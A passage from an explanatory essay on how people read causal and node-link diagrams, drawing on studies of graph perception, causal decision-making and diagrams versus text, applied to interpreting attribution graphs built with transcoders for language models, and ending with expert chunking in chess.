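| Wrong paths twice as slow | 8 seconds (+33%) | 84 seconds (+91%) |

The reader behaves the same way in both graphs, but a researcher who tested only the small graph would conclude that the path matters most, while testing only the large graph would lead to the opposite conclusion.

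Unlike Yoghourdjian and colleagues, Ware and colleagues did not vary the number of nodes, so size could not be one of their predictors. Yoghourdjian and colleagues also chose start and end nodes on opposite sides of the drawing to make people search across most of it.

The two kinds of property also overlap. One of the 2020 graphs, with 25 nodes and 50 edges, had six paths tied for shortest between the highlighted nodes, and 33 of the drawing's 57 edge crossings were on those paths. In such a small drawing, counting the crossings on the shortest paths largely amounts to counting all crossings.

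More recently, Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that people did better at a shortest-path task as stress decreased. Stress is a property of the whole drawing, but reducing it probably straightens individual paths as well, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

In a simplified diagram with 20 supernodes, it therefore makes sense to draw the main path straight and keep other lines off it.

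### How errors accumulate

Long paths are also harder to follow correctly. If a reader follows each edge correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of following all *k* edges correctly is *p*ᵏ.

| Accuracy per hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 48% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% |

If a reader follows each hop correctly 95% of the time, about three in ten attempts at a seven-hop path will contain at least one mistake. To get all seven hops right 95% of the time, the reader would need about 99.3% accuracy per hop. The 95% accuracy per hop is an assumption, though it is similar to what Holten and colleagues measured for single edges in sparse graphs.

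Errors on different hops may not be independent, so with 95% accuracy on each of seven hops, the chance of getting the whole path right can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 95% if errors always occur together, for example because a reader misunderstands the arrowheads and gets every hop wrong. It is 65% if no attempt contains more than one error, because the seven 5% risks then add up to 35%.

Errors could occur together because some readers are more careful than others, because some drawings are more confusing, or because the same bundle of lines in a cluttered area affects several hops in a row. Suppose half of all readers have an accuracy of 99% per hop and the other half 91%. The average is still 95%, but 72% of attempts at seven hops would be completely correct, slightly more than the 70% expected if errors were independent.

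Readers can also notice a mistake and go back. Someone who follows a line from "Copenhagen" to a feature for basketball will probably check the line again. The calculation leaves out such corrections, so it may overestimate errors for graphs with good labels. But labels only help readers catch implausible mistakes. A reader who wrongly goes from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin" has no reason to check the line, because the connection makes sense.

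### Path length in attribution graphs

If every hop takes time and can go wrong, a graph with shorter paths should be easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues use the average path length from the words of the prompt to the output as a measure of a graph's complexity. They compare two types of transcoder, the network whose features replace the neurons of the MLPs:

- A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP in a single layer. Its features read the model's activity at that layer and contribute only to the output of that layer's MLP. Covering the whole model takes one transcoder for each layer.
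- A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers together. Each feature still reads the activity at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one.

On the same prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

To work out how much influence paths of each length have, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges. Suppose an output gets 0.4 of its input directly from a word and 0.6 from a feature that gets all its input from the same word. The one-hop path then has a strength of 0.4 and the two-hop path a strength of 0.6, so the average path length, weighted by strength, is 1.6 hops.

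If readers follow each hop correctly 95% of the time, they would follow a path of average length correctly about 89% of the time in the cross-layer graph and 83% in the per-layer graph. This is a useful but modest gain. The averages also include many easy direct connections, and the path that explains the model's answer may be much longer.

### The Copenhagen chain

The difference is much larger for the chain of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a path of length 7 that the cross-layer transcoder collapses into the first layer.

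Suppose seven successive layers of the model each add one unit of a "Copenhagen" signal. Per-layer transcoders need seven Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next, because a feature can contribute only at its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature in the first layer can contribute a unit at each of the seven layers. A later feature that responds to Copenhagen receives seven units either way, but the cross-layer graph shows them as one edge from one node. Training penalises the transcoder for having many active features, so it favours using the single feature.

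If the transcoders miss a single feature in a long chain, the path breaks and the reader can't trace the cause any further back. The shorter graph avoids this problem because it has one feature in place of the chain. The reader also doesn't have to work out that seven features with the same label do much the same thing.

But the shorter graph can also hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain, missing from the cross-layer graph, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. This resembles a loop, but the graph has no cycle because every effect runs to a later layer.

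Suppose that a late Copenhagen feature receives four units of input from an early Copenhagen feature and one unit from Denmark. A cross-layer transcoder could attribute all five units to the early Copenhagen feature. Someone who followed every edge of that graph correctly would expect the Copenhagen signal to stay at five if a researcher suppressed Denmark, but it would fall to four.

Ameisen and colleagues call the cross-layer graph unfaithful only to the extent that the original model also contains this reinforcement. The per-layer graph can't prove that the model does, because per-layer transcoders are imitations too. A direct test would suppress the Denmark features in the model's middle layers and check whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' usual method, an intervention has no knock-on effects on the MLPs within the range of layers where researchers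 apply it, so a range that included the late Copenhagen features would hide the effect.

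## Drawing causal conclusions from a diagram

A reader who has traced a path from A to C knows that A can affect C, but still has to combine all the paths between them to predict what a change in A will do to C.

In *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, Mason (2013) gave 160 people recruited online a causal model with six variables and ten links, either as a diagram or as text. The variables were letters for some people and real things for others, such as the injuries, psychological distress and premature deaths of combat veterans. In one task, people listed every way one variable could affect another, and there were five paths to find. In another, they were told that two variables were correlated and used the model to explain why. The score was the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number possible. People with diagrams averaged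 0.72 for listing paths and 0.31 for explaining the correlation.

In the veterans' version, distress was correlated with premature death. Distress affects death both directly and through smoking and physical activity. But injury also affects both distress and death, so the two would be correlated even if distress did no harm. A reader who overlooks injury will expect treatment for distress to prevent more deaths than it would.

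The low score probably exaggerates the difficulty. Unlike the path question, which asked for all the ways, the correlation question asked only for an explanation. Its answer key had four parts, so someone who gave one good explanation and stopped would have scored about 0.25.

### Two strong paths that cancel

Suppose that A affects D through B and also through C, and that all effects are linear.

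| Path | Calculation | Change in D for one more unit of A |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → D | 0.6 × 0.5 | +0.30 |
| A → C → D | −0.4 × 0.9 | −0.36 |
| Total | | −0.06 |

Someone who traces only the path through B will predict that D rises by 0.30, when it falls by 0.06. An experimenter who changed only A would find almost no effect on D, and might conclude that A doesn't affect it. But the same change in A would raise D by 0.30 if the experimenter held C fixed, and lower D by 0.36 if they held B fixed instead.

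When two paths nearly cancel, small errors can reverse the sign of the total. If both edges on the path through B were 10% stronger, at 0.66 and 0.55, that path would contribute 0.363 and the total would be slightly positive. Simplifying the diagram can cause a larger error. The −0.4 edge is the weakest of the four, even though it belongs to the stronger path, so removing the weakest edge would leave only the path with the positive effect. A measure of influence that ignores signs would make A's influence on D look strong, at 0.66, because it adds 0.30 and 0.36 instead of letting them cancel.

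In experiments on causal diagrams, people have mostly had to choose an action or name a cause. These experiments don't show how often readers get totals like this one wrong.

### How quickly paths multiply

Even without negative edges, a modest graph can have far more paths than a reader could realistically check. For example, a graph could have four layers of five nodes, with an edge from every node to every node in the next layer. A source has an edge to every node in the first layer, and every node in the last layer has an edge to a target. This graph has 22 nodes and 85 edges (five from the source, 25 between each pair of neighbouring layers, and five into the target), but 625 paths from source to target.

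A path from source to target passes through one of the five nodes in each of the four layers, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about an hour and three quarters. A fifth layer would bring the graph to only 27 nodes and 110 edges, but would increase the number of paths to 3,125.

There is a much faster way to calculate the total effect when the effects are linear:

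1. Write the source's effect on each node in the first layer next to that node.
2. For each node in the next layer, multiply every incoming edge by the number written at its start, and add up the results.
3. Repeat this for each layer until the target.

This takes 80 multiplications, whereas working out each path separately takes 2,500. A computer can do the 80 instantly, and a patient person could do them on paper.

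Whether a person can briefly explain how the source affects the target depends on how the influence is spread over the paths, which the total doesn't show. Suppose all the edges are positive, and the edges into each node are scaled to add up to 1. If they are all equally strong, each path carries 0.16% of the influence, and any 20 paths together carry only 3.2%. But if one edge into each node with five inputs carries 90%, and the other four share the rest, a single path carries about 66%. A diagram of that path would then be a reasonable summary, even though the two graphs have the same nodes and edges.

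### Feedback loops

A loop creates infinitely many paths, because a reader can go round it any number of times. Suppose each unit of A adds 0.5 to B, and each unit of B adds 0.5 to A. An initial one-unit increase in A then adds another 0.25 to A after one trip round the loop, 0.0625 after the second, and so on, for a total increase of about 1.33.

People often misjudge systems with feedback, especially when there are delays. The management researcher John Sterman studied this in 1989 with the beer distribution game, in which each player runs one stage of a supply chain and orders stock that arrives only some weeks later. Customer demand rises once and then stays constant, but orders and stocks typically swing widely. Players keep ordering because they don't allow enough for the stock they have already ordered.

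Readers of an attribution graph don't face this problem, because the graph for one prompt has no cycles. Each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, but each new word has its own graph. Some researchers, including Grabinger, Hauser and Mottok in *On the perception of graph layouts*, exclude cycles from causal graphs by definition, on the grounds that an effect cannot influence its own cause.

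### Whether causal diagrams improve decisions

Causal diagrams can make decisions worse. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. Some saw only the question, while others also saw either a small diagram of the causes of weight gain, with plus and minus signs on the arrows, or a text with the same content. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause.

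Fewer people chose it when they had the diagram. Later experiments used questions about managing type 2 diabetes and reducing the risk of a retirement portfolio. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last figure for the portfolio question combines the results of people who saw a diagram and people who read a text.

| Question | Participants | No causal information | With causal information |
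|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Managing diabetes | People without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing investment risk | General public | 70.3% | 58.0% |

The losses on the weight and investment questions and the gain among people without diabetes were statistically significant. The loss among people with diabetes was not, because there were only 23 of them. Of these, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it.

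On the weight question, most people who didn't choose the healthy diet chose the weekend walk, and a larger share chose the walk with the diagram (14.5%) than without it (9.1%). An arrow can remind people that exercise affects weight, but it doesn't show that one short walk a week is too little to matter. Readers of a circuit graph can make the same mistake by treating every visible path as important.

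People could generally use causal diagrams to answer questions about made-up situations. On three questions about factory switches, robots and telepathic aliens, they chose correctly 81.0% of the time with diagrams, compared with 65.2% on the two real-world questions in the same experiment. The questions differed in more than familiarity, so this comparison alone doesn't show why accuracy differed.

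### How much detail helps

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) suspected that the earlier diagrams had done harm because they included causes irrelevant to the decision. They wrote questions on 12 everyday topics, such as saving money, choosing a college and donating to charity. The complex diagram for each topic had 12 nodes and 12 to 16 edges. The simple diagram had only the part that led to the correct answer. Another version showed the complex diagram with this part highlighted in orange. The table gives the estimated accuracy in three experiments with 300, 300 and 400 people.

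| What people saw | Simple or complex | Highlighting | Small additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 59.0% | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| Complex diagram | 60.4% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Complex diagram with the relevant part highlighted | – | 81.1% | – |
| Simple diagram | 72.5% | – | 74.6% |
| Simple diagram plus two nodes and two edges | – | – | 63.3% |

The complex diagrams did not help significantly in any of these experiments, while the simple and highlighted ones did. Adding two nodes and edges to a simple diagram removed most of its benefit, even though the additions were meant to help people rule out a wrong answer.

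These complex diagrams were smaller and sparser than any graph in the 2020 experiment on shortest paths, so people are very unlikely to have had trouble following the lines. Kleinberg and Marsh concluded that the main difficulty was deciding which part of the diagram mattered. Highlighting helped even though it left all the other information in place, which fits this explanation.

But the researchers built the simple and highlighted diagrams around the correct answer. The experiments therefore show that people follow good advice in the form of a diagram, but not that they reason better about a mechanism from a small diagram when the question isn't known in advance. Whoever simplifies a circuit graph has to decide which paths matter, and a reader with a different question may need one of the removed paths.

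In another experiment, 800 participants chose how much information they wanted on each topic. They asked for the simple diagram 42% of the time and the complex one 14% of the time. Accuracy was 80.2% with the simple diagram and 77.0% with the two extra nodes, but the difference was not significant. This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because people who asked for a little more information may have been better able to use it or more interested in the topic.

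### What readers already believe

Zheng and colleagues proposed that causal diagrams help people who are new to a subject but interfere with the beliefs of people with experience of it. A newcomer can accept the diagram as drawn, while an experienced reader has to reconcile it with an existing idea of how things work and may become less sure of a correct answer.

The diabetes results fit this idea only partly. People who cared for someone with diabetes presumably knew something about it, yet the diagram seemed to help them as much as it helped complete newcomers. With the diagram, 20 of 23 carers were correct, compared with 14 of 23 without it. On the investment question, the largest drop was among people who said they knew less about finance than others their age, from 80.6% without information to 51.6% with a diagram. The theory predicts the opposite, but experience made no significant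 difference to the effect of causal information, so this difference between groups could be due to chance.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to make four decisions about health and finance and to explain each choice. Accuracy was again lower with a diagram (50.1%) or a text (53.5%) than with neither (61.6%). People with a diagram mentioned prior knowledge and experience less often, but they still considered factors beyond the diagram, including side effects, how hard an action would be, and their own preferences. One participant rejected medication because "we're overmedicating people".

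People given a diagram were more likely to be correct if they said they had relied only on the information provided. Among people given a text, those whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, and those whose beliefs did not match it at all did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that partial agreement is hardest because people try to combine two accounts that don't fully agree. The study was exploratory and did not check whether participants' beliefs were true, so it can't show whether someone with accurate knowledge would have the same trouble.

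Familiar variable names can also lower performance on tasks that involve no decision. Among Mason's participants with diagrams, those whose variables were letters scored 0.83 for listing paths, and those whose variables had real-world names scored 0.61. Both groups made few outright errors, but the group with real-world names left out more paths. Mason had checked beforehand that the links seemed plausible, so disagreement with the diagram probably wasn't the reason. Some people may have listed fewer paths because names like "psychological distress" take longer to type than "H".

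Circuit researchers also have beliefs about how a task should work. Someone who learned to add 36 and 59 by carrying a one may look for a carrying step in the graph and mistake a feature that does something else for one. But the participants in these experiments were members of the public choosing between four options, so extending the results to researchers who spend hours on a graph is a guess.

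### Root causes and direct causes

A diagram can also change which cause people want to act on. In one question, Kleinberg and Marsh asked people to advise a man who wanted to lose weight. Without a diagram, 96% advised him to add vegetables to his meals and 1% advised him to skip the commercials. With the simple diagram, a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose the commercials. With the complex diagram, the figures were 85% and 12%.

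In a simple chain, acting on the direct cause is more reliable than acting on an earlier one. Zheng and colleagues used a chain of aliens who pass on thoughts 90% of the time. Planting a thought of ice cream in the second alien makes the third think of it 90% of the time, but planting it in the first works only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Still, 23.4% of the people with a diagram chose the first alien. In a larger graph, the first node may be the better choice, because it can have several paths to the outcome. In the Dallas graph, for example, the shortcut lets the Dallas features influence "say Austin" even if someone suppresses the Texas features.

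Readers cannot always tell which node is the root. Bae, Helldin and Riveiro (2017), in *Understanding Indirect Causal Relationships in Node-Link Graphs*, found that arranging the nodes in causal order was not crucial for understanding indirect causes. They thought nodes with many connections, and edges with high strength or certainty, might influence which causes and effects people picked.

A related experiment, *Identifying Root Cause and Derived Effects in Causal Relationships* (2017), showed 44 people part of a map of the causes of obesity, with 18 nodes and 20 edges. They saw it once in a layered layout and once in a force-directed one, and named the root cause each time. The most common reasons for their choices were that the node was a starting point (38%) or that it influenced the whole diagram (28%), while 13% gave personal views such as the importance of family support. Four people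 chose "individualism" in the force-directed layout, although an arrow led to it from "cultural background", and nobody chose it in the layered layout. More than a quarter of the responses to the force-directed layout were blank, compared with 2% for the layered one. The overall effect of layout on the choice of root cause was not quite significant, but a layered layout seems to make people more willing to answer.

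### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

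One possible reason is that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, a confusion described in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Labels on a circuit diagram could encourage a similar mistake. A reader who sees an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" knows what each group of features is for, but may not notice that the diagram leaves out how the model moved the information about Texas to the end of the sentence. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion could grow when people take a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. A tidy diagram from an expert team might have this effect.

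The available evidence on causal diagrams does not show such an effect, however. Zheng and colleagues repeated the weight and diabetes questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. Among people without diabetes, the diagram raised the share who were very confident about the diabetes question from 41.7% to 68.8%, but it also raised accuracy from 66.9% to 86.6%. On the weight question, confidence and accuracy both fell. But participants only had to choose the best of four actions, which requires much less understanding than explaining a mechanism, and they were not asked to explain anything before they rated their confidence.

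In a more direct test, people would rate their understanding of a mechanism before studying a diagram of it, after studying it, and again after trying to predict the results of several interventions. Another group would do the same with a diagram that had the same labels but the wrong arrows. If studying the diagram raised ratings equally in both groups, the feeling of understanding would not depend on whether the diagram was right.

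Circuit researchers can guard against the illusion by writing down a prediction before each intervention. In the addition example, the model answered 91 instead of the expected 92. Someone who had not written down 92 beforehand might have seen that only the last digit changed and counted the result as a success.

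## When a diagram explains a mechanism better than prose

In the 2025 experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues on everyday decisions, people given a causal diagram did no better than people given the same information as text. Diagrams work better than text for some other tasks, mainly because readers spend less time searching for the facts they need.

### The same facts, but more searching

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two ways a text and a diagram can be equivalent. The two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy with one is also quick and easy with the other. A table of coordinates and a curve plotted from it are informationally equivalent, but the highest point is much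 easier to spot on the curve.

Their main example is a physics problem. A weight of 1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end supports part of a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C supports the rest of the second weight. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be if nothing moves.

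Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as "the first weight hangs from this rope", and worked out how many statements a simple program would have to check at each step. The program searches its own new results first, then goes through the list in order.

| Step | Result | Items checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rope holding the first weight | 1 | 25 |
| Same rope, on the other side of pulley A | 1 | 7 |
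| Rope holding pulley A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| Same rope, between pulleys B and C | 2 | 19 |
| Same rope, beyond pulley C | 2 | 14 |
| Rope joining pulley C to the second weight | 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| Second weight | 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |

The total is 138 checks. In the diagram version, the program can read everything at its current location and move to any neighbouring one. It makes the same seven inferences but does almost no searching, because it never has more than two places to go next. In three of the steps it might try the wrong rule, but that attempt fails immediately.

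The first and last steps take the most work because each rule applies only if no other rope holds the weight. The program has to check every item on the list to confirm this, whereas someone with a diagram just looks at the weight. Causal graphs raise the same problem, since a missing edge means there is no direct effect.

These counts come from analysing a model, not from timing people, and they depend on the assumption that the text has no index and the reader searches it in order. But Larkin and Simon mention that everyone they had seen attempt the problem began by sketching it.

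The pulley diagram resembles the real pulleys, while the position of a box in a causal diagram usually has no physical meaning. Larkin and Simon argue that diagrams that don't resemble their subject can have the same advantages, using supply and demand curves and force diagrams as examples. These advantages depend on how people draw the diagrams. By convention, a force diagram shows all the forces acting on one object, so everything needed for one equation is in one place. Beginners sometimes put a force in the diagram for the wrong object and lose this benefit.

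Circuit graphs with dozens of edges at each node also lose the advantage over prose, because looking at one node narrows the search far less than it does in the pulley problem.

### Experiments with readers

Mayer (1997) points out that students can read every word of a causal explanation and still be unable to solve problems with it. In 1990, he and Joan Gallini tested whether illustrations help people understand texts about devices such as pumps and brakes. Some illustrations labelled only the device's parts, and others only the steps in its operation. A third kind showed the device in different states and labelled both parts and steps. Only the third kind consistently improved recall of the explanation and creative problem solving. It didn't consistently improve memory for the exact wording, and it helped mainly students who knew little about the subject.

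Box-and-arrow causal diagrams can also help. McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, gave students a 1,385-word text on how space travel affects the body. Some students also had a diagram of five chains of effects that all began with the lack of gravity. These students understood the chains better than those who had only the text, even when both groups had the same study time, but they remembered the main ideas no better. In a second experiment, students studied either the diagram or the text, and the two groups did not differ on either measure.

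*Text, images and diagrams as information providers* (Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert, 2017) repeated the comparison in Dutch with 91 secondary school pupils, whose average age was 17. The pupils later listed as many steps of each chain as they could.

| Material | Study time | Steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Text and diagram | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
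| Text and images | 8 minutes | 33% |

The diagram alone was significantly better than the text and diagram together. (The published *p*-value of .0015 doesn't match the test statistic, which implies about .03.) The other three groups did not differ significantly from each other, so adding the diagram to the text did not clearly help, unlike in 2007. Recall of the main ideas did not differ between groups.

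The test favoured the diagram, which contained only the chains that the pupils had to recall, while the text also included secondary information. Verbrugge and colleagues offer this as the straightforward explanation for how well pupils did with the diagram alone despite the shorter study time. A text cut down to the same chains might have done just as well.

Adding a diagram may also help simply because readers see the same information twice, an argument by Ortegren, Serra and England described in the Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words*. In *The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships*, McCrudden, Schraw and Lehman (2009) had some people reread the text while others studied a diagram or a list of the causal steps. The diagram and the list both led to better recall of the steps, and better answers on new problems and indirect effects,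 than rereading did. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit, although Verbrugge and colleagues suspect that people put less effort into a text they have just read.

The good results with the list matter more for choosing between diagrams and prose, because they suggest that much of the benefit comes from stating each causal step explicitly, which a writer can also do in prose.

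The evidence from other fields is mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Ainsworth and Loizou, 20 people studied the circulation of the blood and explained it to themselves as they went. The ten who had diagrams did significantly better on later tests than the ten who had text. But when McGowan and Lunn added diagrams to pension statements, the diagrams had at best a marginal effect on recall or comprehension.

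### Text and diagrams for software

Software developers often have to learn how a system works from both text and diagrams. *Architecture design in global and model-centric software development* (Heijstek, 2012) reports an experiment by Heijstek, Thomas Kühne and Michel Chaudron that found no advantage for diagrams. The 47 participants, mostly students but including 12 professional developers, answered questions about four software designs. Each design came with a page of text and a page with a diagram, one of which had less detail.

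Participants answered an average of 7.70 out of 12 questions correctly when the text was more detailed and 7.35 when the diagram was. This difference was not significant, and neither was the difference in response time. Diagrams also had no overall advantage on the five questions about how parts of the system were connected, where the researchers had most expected one.

This was a weak test of those five questions because both pages always contained the answer, so participants could use whichever format they preferred, even when the other was more detailed. The experiment therefore shows only that making one page more detailed made little difference. It did not compare people who had only text with people who had only a diagram.

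Video recordings showed that about 62% of people relied mainly on the diagrams. They answered faster and rated diagrams as more effective, but those who used text more got more answers right. Heijstek suggests that diagrams gave some developers false confidence, since they were more willing to infer an answer from the diagram than to check the text. Three of the 12 questions had no answer in either the diagrams or the text, so anyone who inferred one would have been wrong. But the people who used text more were also more experienced, which could explain their higher scores.

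In an experiment by Jolak and colleagues (2020) with 240 software engineering students at four universities, diagrams led to more active discussion than text and better recall of a design's details. Wilson (2022) summarises the results in *The Effect of Textual vs. Graphical Software Design Descriptions on Software Design*. Discussing a design with a colleague is a different task from answering questions alone, so the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

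### Looking back and forth

Even a good diagram and a good text can be hard to use together. In 1993, Hegarty and Just tracked people's eyes as they studied a text and picture of a pulley system. After reading a sentence or clause, people looked at the parts it mentioned in the picture, then went back to the text. They seemed to understand a small piece of the text first and then use the picture to build a fuller model of the system.

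Each switch between the text and the diagram takes effort, because the reader has to remember the sentence while looking for the right part of the picture. Researchers call this split attention, a form of extraneous load in cognitive load theory. It arises when readers need both sources to understand the explanation and the two are far apart. A circuit diagram with numbered boxes and a key at the bottom of the page has this problem. Writing each label, such as "say a capital", inside its box removes it.

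When a text and a diagram each make sense alone, readers may instead waste effort comparing them, only to find the same information in both. This could be why the pupils in the 2017 experiment did worse with both than with the diagram alone, although the secondary information in the text would also explain the result.

How much a diagram helps also depends on what readers already know. Two kinds of knowledge have opposite effects:

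- Knowledge of the subject can make a diagram less necessary. An engineer who knows how a brake works can picture the missing steps, which may be why Mayer and Gallini's illustrations mainly helped beginners.
- Knowledge of the notation makes a diagram more useful. Larkin and Simon argue that students who can't draw physical conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless.

Beginners often lack both, so a diagram isn't always the right choice for them. In one experiment on a text about cell division, readers with little knowledge benefited from diagrams only when the text left the connections between its ideas unstated and the diagrams were integrated with the text. Someone new to attribution graphs may similarly need a sentence explaining what an arrow means before the diagram is useful.

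### What each form expresses easily

Sentences come one after another, so a writer who describes two parallel routes has to put one first. Readers may then assume that the first route happens earlier or matters more. A diagram shows both routes at once. It also makes it easy to see where one cause branches into several effects or several causes converge on one effect.

Some other information is much easier to put into words:

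- Conditions, such as "this feature becomes active only if both inputs are present".
- Exceptions, such as "except when the city shares its name with a state".
- Uncertainty, such as "this edge probably reflects an error in the transcoder".
- The reason an edge matters, such as "without it, the model would name a different capital".

A designer could invent a symbol for each of these, but readers would have to learn it, and many symbols already have other meanings. For a single exception, a short note is usually simpler.

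### The Dallas mechanism in both forms

The Dallas prompt shows how this works in a small case. The following comparison is an illustration, not evidence, because nobody has timed readers on these two versions. The first is a paragraph:

> Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate features that make "Austin" a more likely answer. The Dallas features also affect the "Austin" features by a route that bypasses Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the Texas step matters. This account covers only one prompt and doesn't explain why the model's attention went where it did.

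The second is a diagram with six boxes in four rows. "Dallas" and "capital" are in the bottom row, with "Texas" above "Dallas" and "say a capital" above "capital". Arrows lead from each box in the bottom row to the one above it, and from there to "say Austin" in the third row. Another arrow runs from "Dallas" past "Texas" to "say Austin", and a final one leads from "say Austin" to the output "Austin" at the top.

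| Question | Probably quicker with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What directly affects "say Austin"? | Diagram | Three arrows end at one box, but the paragraph spreads the three causes over two sentences. |
| Is there a route from Dallas that avoids Texas? | Diagram | The long arrow is visible at once. |
| Does "capital" directly affect "Texas"? | Diagram | There is no arrow between them. In the paragraph, the reader has to check every sentence. |
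| How do researchers know that the Texas step matters? | Paragraph | The diagram doesn't include the experiment. |
| Does the explanation apply to other prompts? | Paragraph | The diagram doesn't show its own limits. |
| Which route to "say Austin" is stronger? | Neither | Both versions leave out the strengths. |

The paragraph contains an experiment and two limits that the diagram lacks, so the two versions are not informationally equivalent. Without its last two sentences, the paragraph would closely match the diagram and would be so short that a reader could probably answer the first three questions almost as quickly as with the diagram.

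The diagram's advantage should grow with the size of the mechanism, as long as the graph stays sparse. Describing a diagram with 20 supernodes and 40 arrows in prose takes 40 statements, one for each arrow. If the writer sorts them by effect, all the causes of "say Austin" are together, but a reader looking for everything "Dallas" affects has to check the whole list. Sorting by cause reverses the problem. In a diagram, a supernode's incoming and outgoing arrows all meet at its box.

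Such a diagram also has room for short notes. A note beside "Texas", such as "replacing this with California gave 'Sacramento'", would let readers see why the step matters without having to look elsewhere.

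## How experts read circuit schematics

A circuit schematic is a node-link diagram of an electronic circuit, with standard symbols for components such as resistors and transistors, and lines for the wires between them. Engineers routinely work from schematics that beginners can't read. If this ability comes from practice, researchers might also learn to read neural circuit graphs that are too large for them today. The usual explanation for the engineers' ability is that experts see chunks, or familiar groups of symbols, where beginners see separate symbols. Psychologists developed the standard method for finding these chunks by studying chess players.

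### Finding chunks in chess

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces on random squares. The table shows how many pieces the players placed correctly on the first attempt. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated the figures for random positions from a graph.

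| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The master did no better than the others on random positions, so better general memory can't explain the master's large advantage on real ones.

Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gap between each piece and the next to find out which pieces they remembered together. They expected short gaps within a chunk and a longer pause while the player retrieved the next chunk. They used a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view, to decide how long a pause marked a new chunk. Players usually placed the next piece within two seconds if they didn't look back at the original, and took about three seconds on average if they did. Chase and Simon therefore treated a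 pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

They then checked this boundary against the positions of the pieces. Pawns that protect each other in a diagonal chain, together with a few similar pairs, made up 18% of the successive pairs that players placed from memory within two seconds. After longer pauses the figure was 2.6%, close to the 1.6% expected by chance. But pairs of neighbouring pieces of different types, with one defending the other, were about four times as common as expected by chance even after a long pause. Players were apparently using the half-built board to help them remember what came next.

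About three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, standard defensive positions around the king, or clusters of pieces of one colour. The pieces in some chunks also shared a purpose. The researchers identified 18 strong attacks in the positions, and for 11 of these the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk.

Chase and Simon had expected all three players to remember the same number of chunks, with the master's chunks being larger. But in middle-game positions the master recalled 7.7 chunks on average and the beginner 5.3. The master may have worked out where some pieces ought to be instead of remembering them. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier estimated that someone who just set up the typical position from master games could get more than 44% of the pieces right.

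Later experiments changed these numbers but supported the method. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, found that the two-second boundary still applied on a computer display, but masters' chunks were larger than those measured in 1973. One likely reason is that a hand can hold only a few chess pieces, so players using a physical board have to pause mid-chunk to pick up more. In *Chunks in expert memory*, players usually recalled no more than three chunks, some containing as many as 15 pieces.

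### The advantage on random positions

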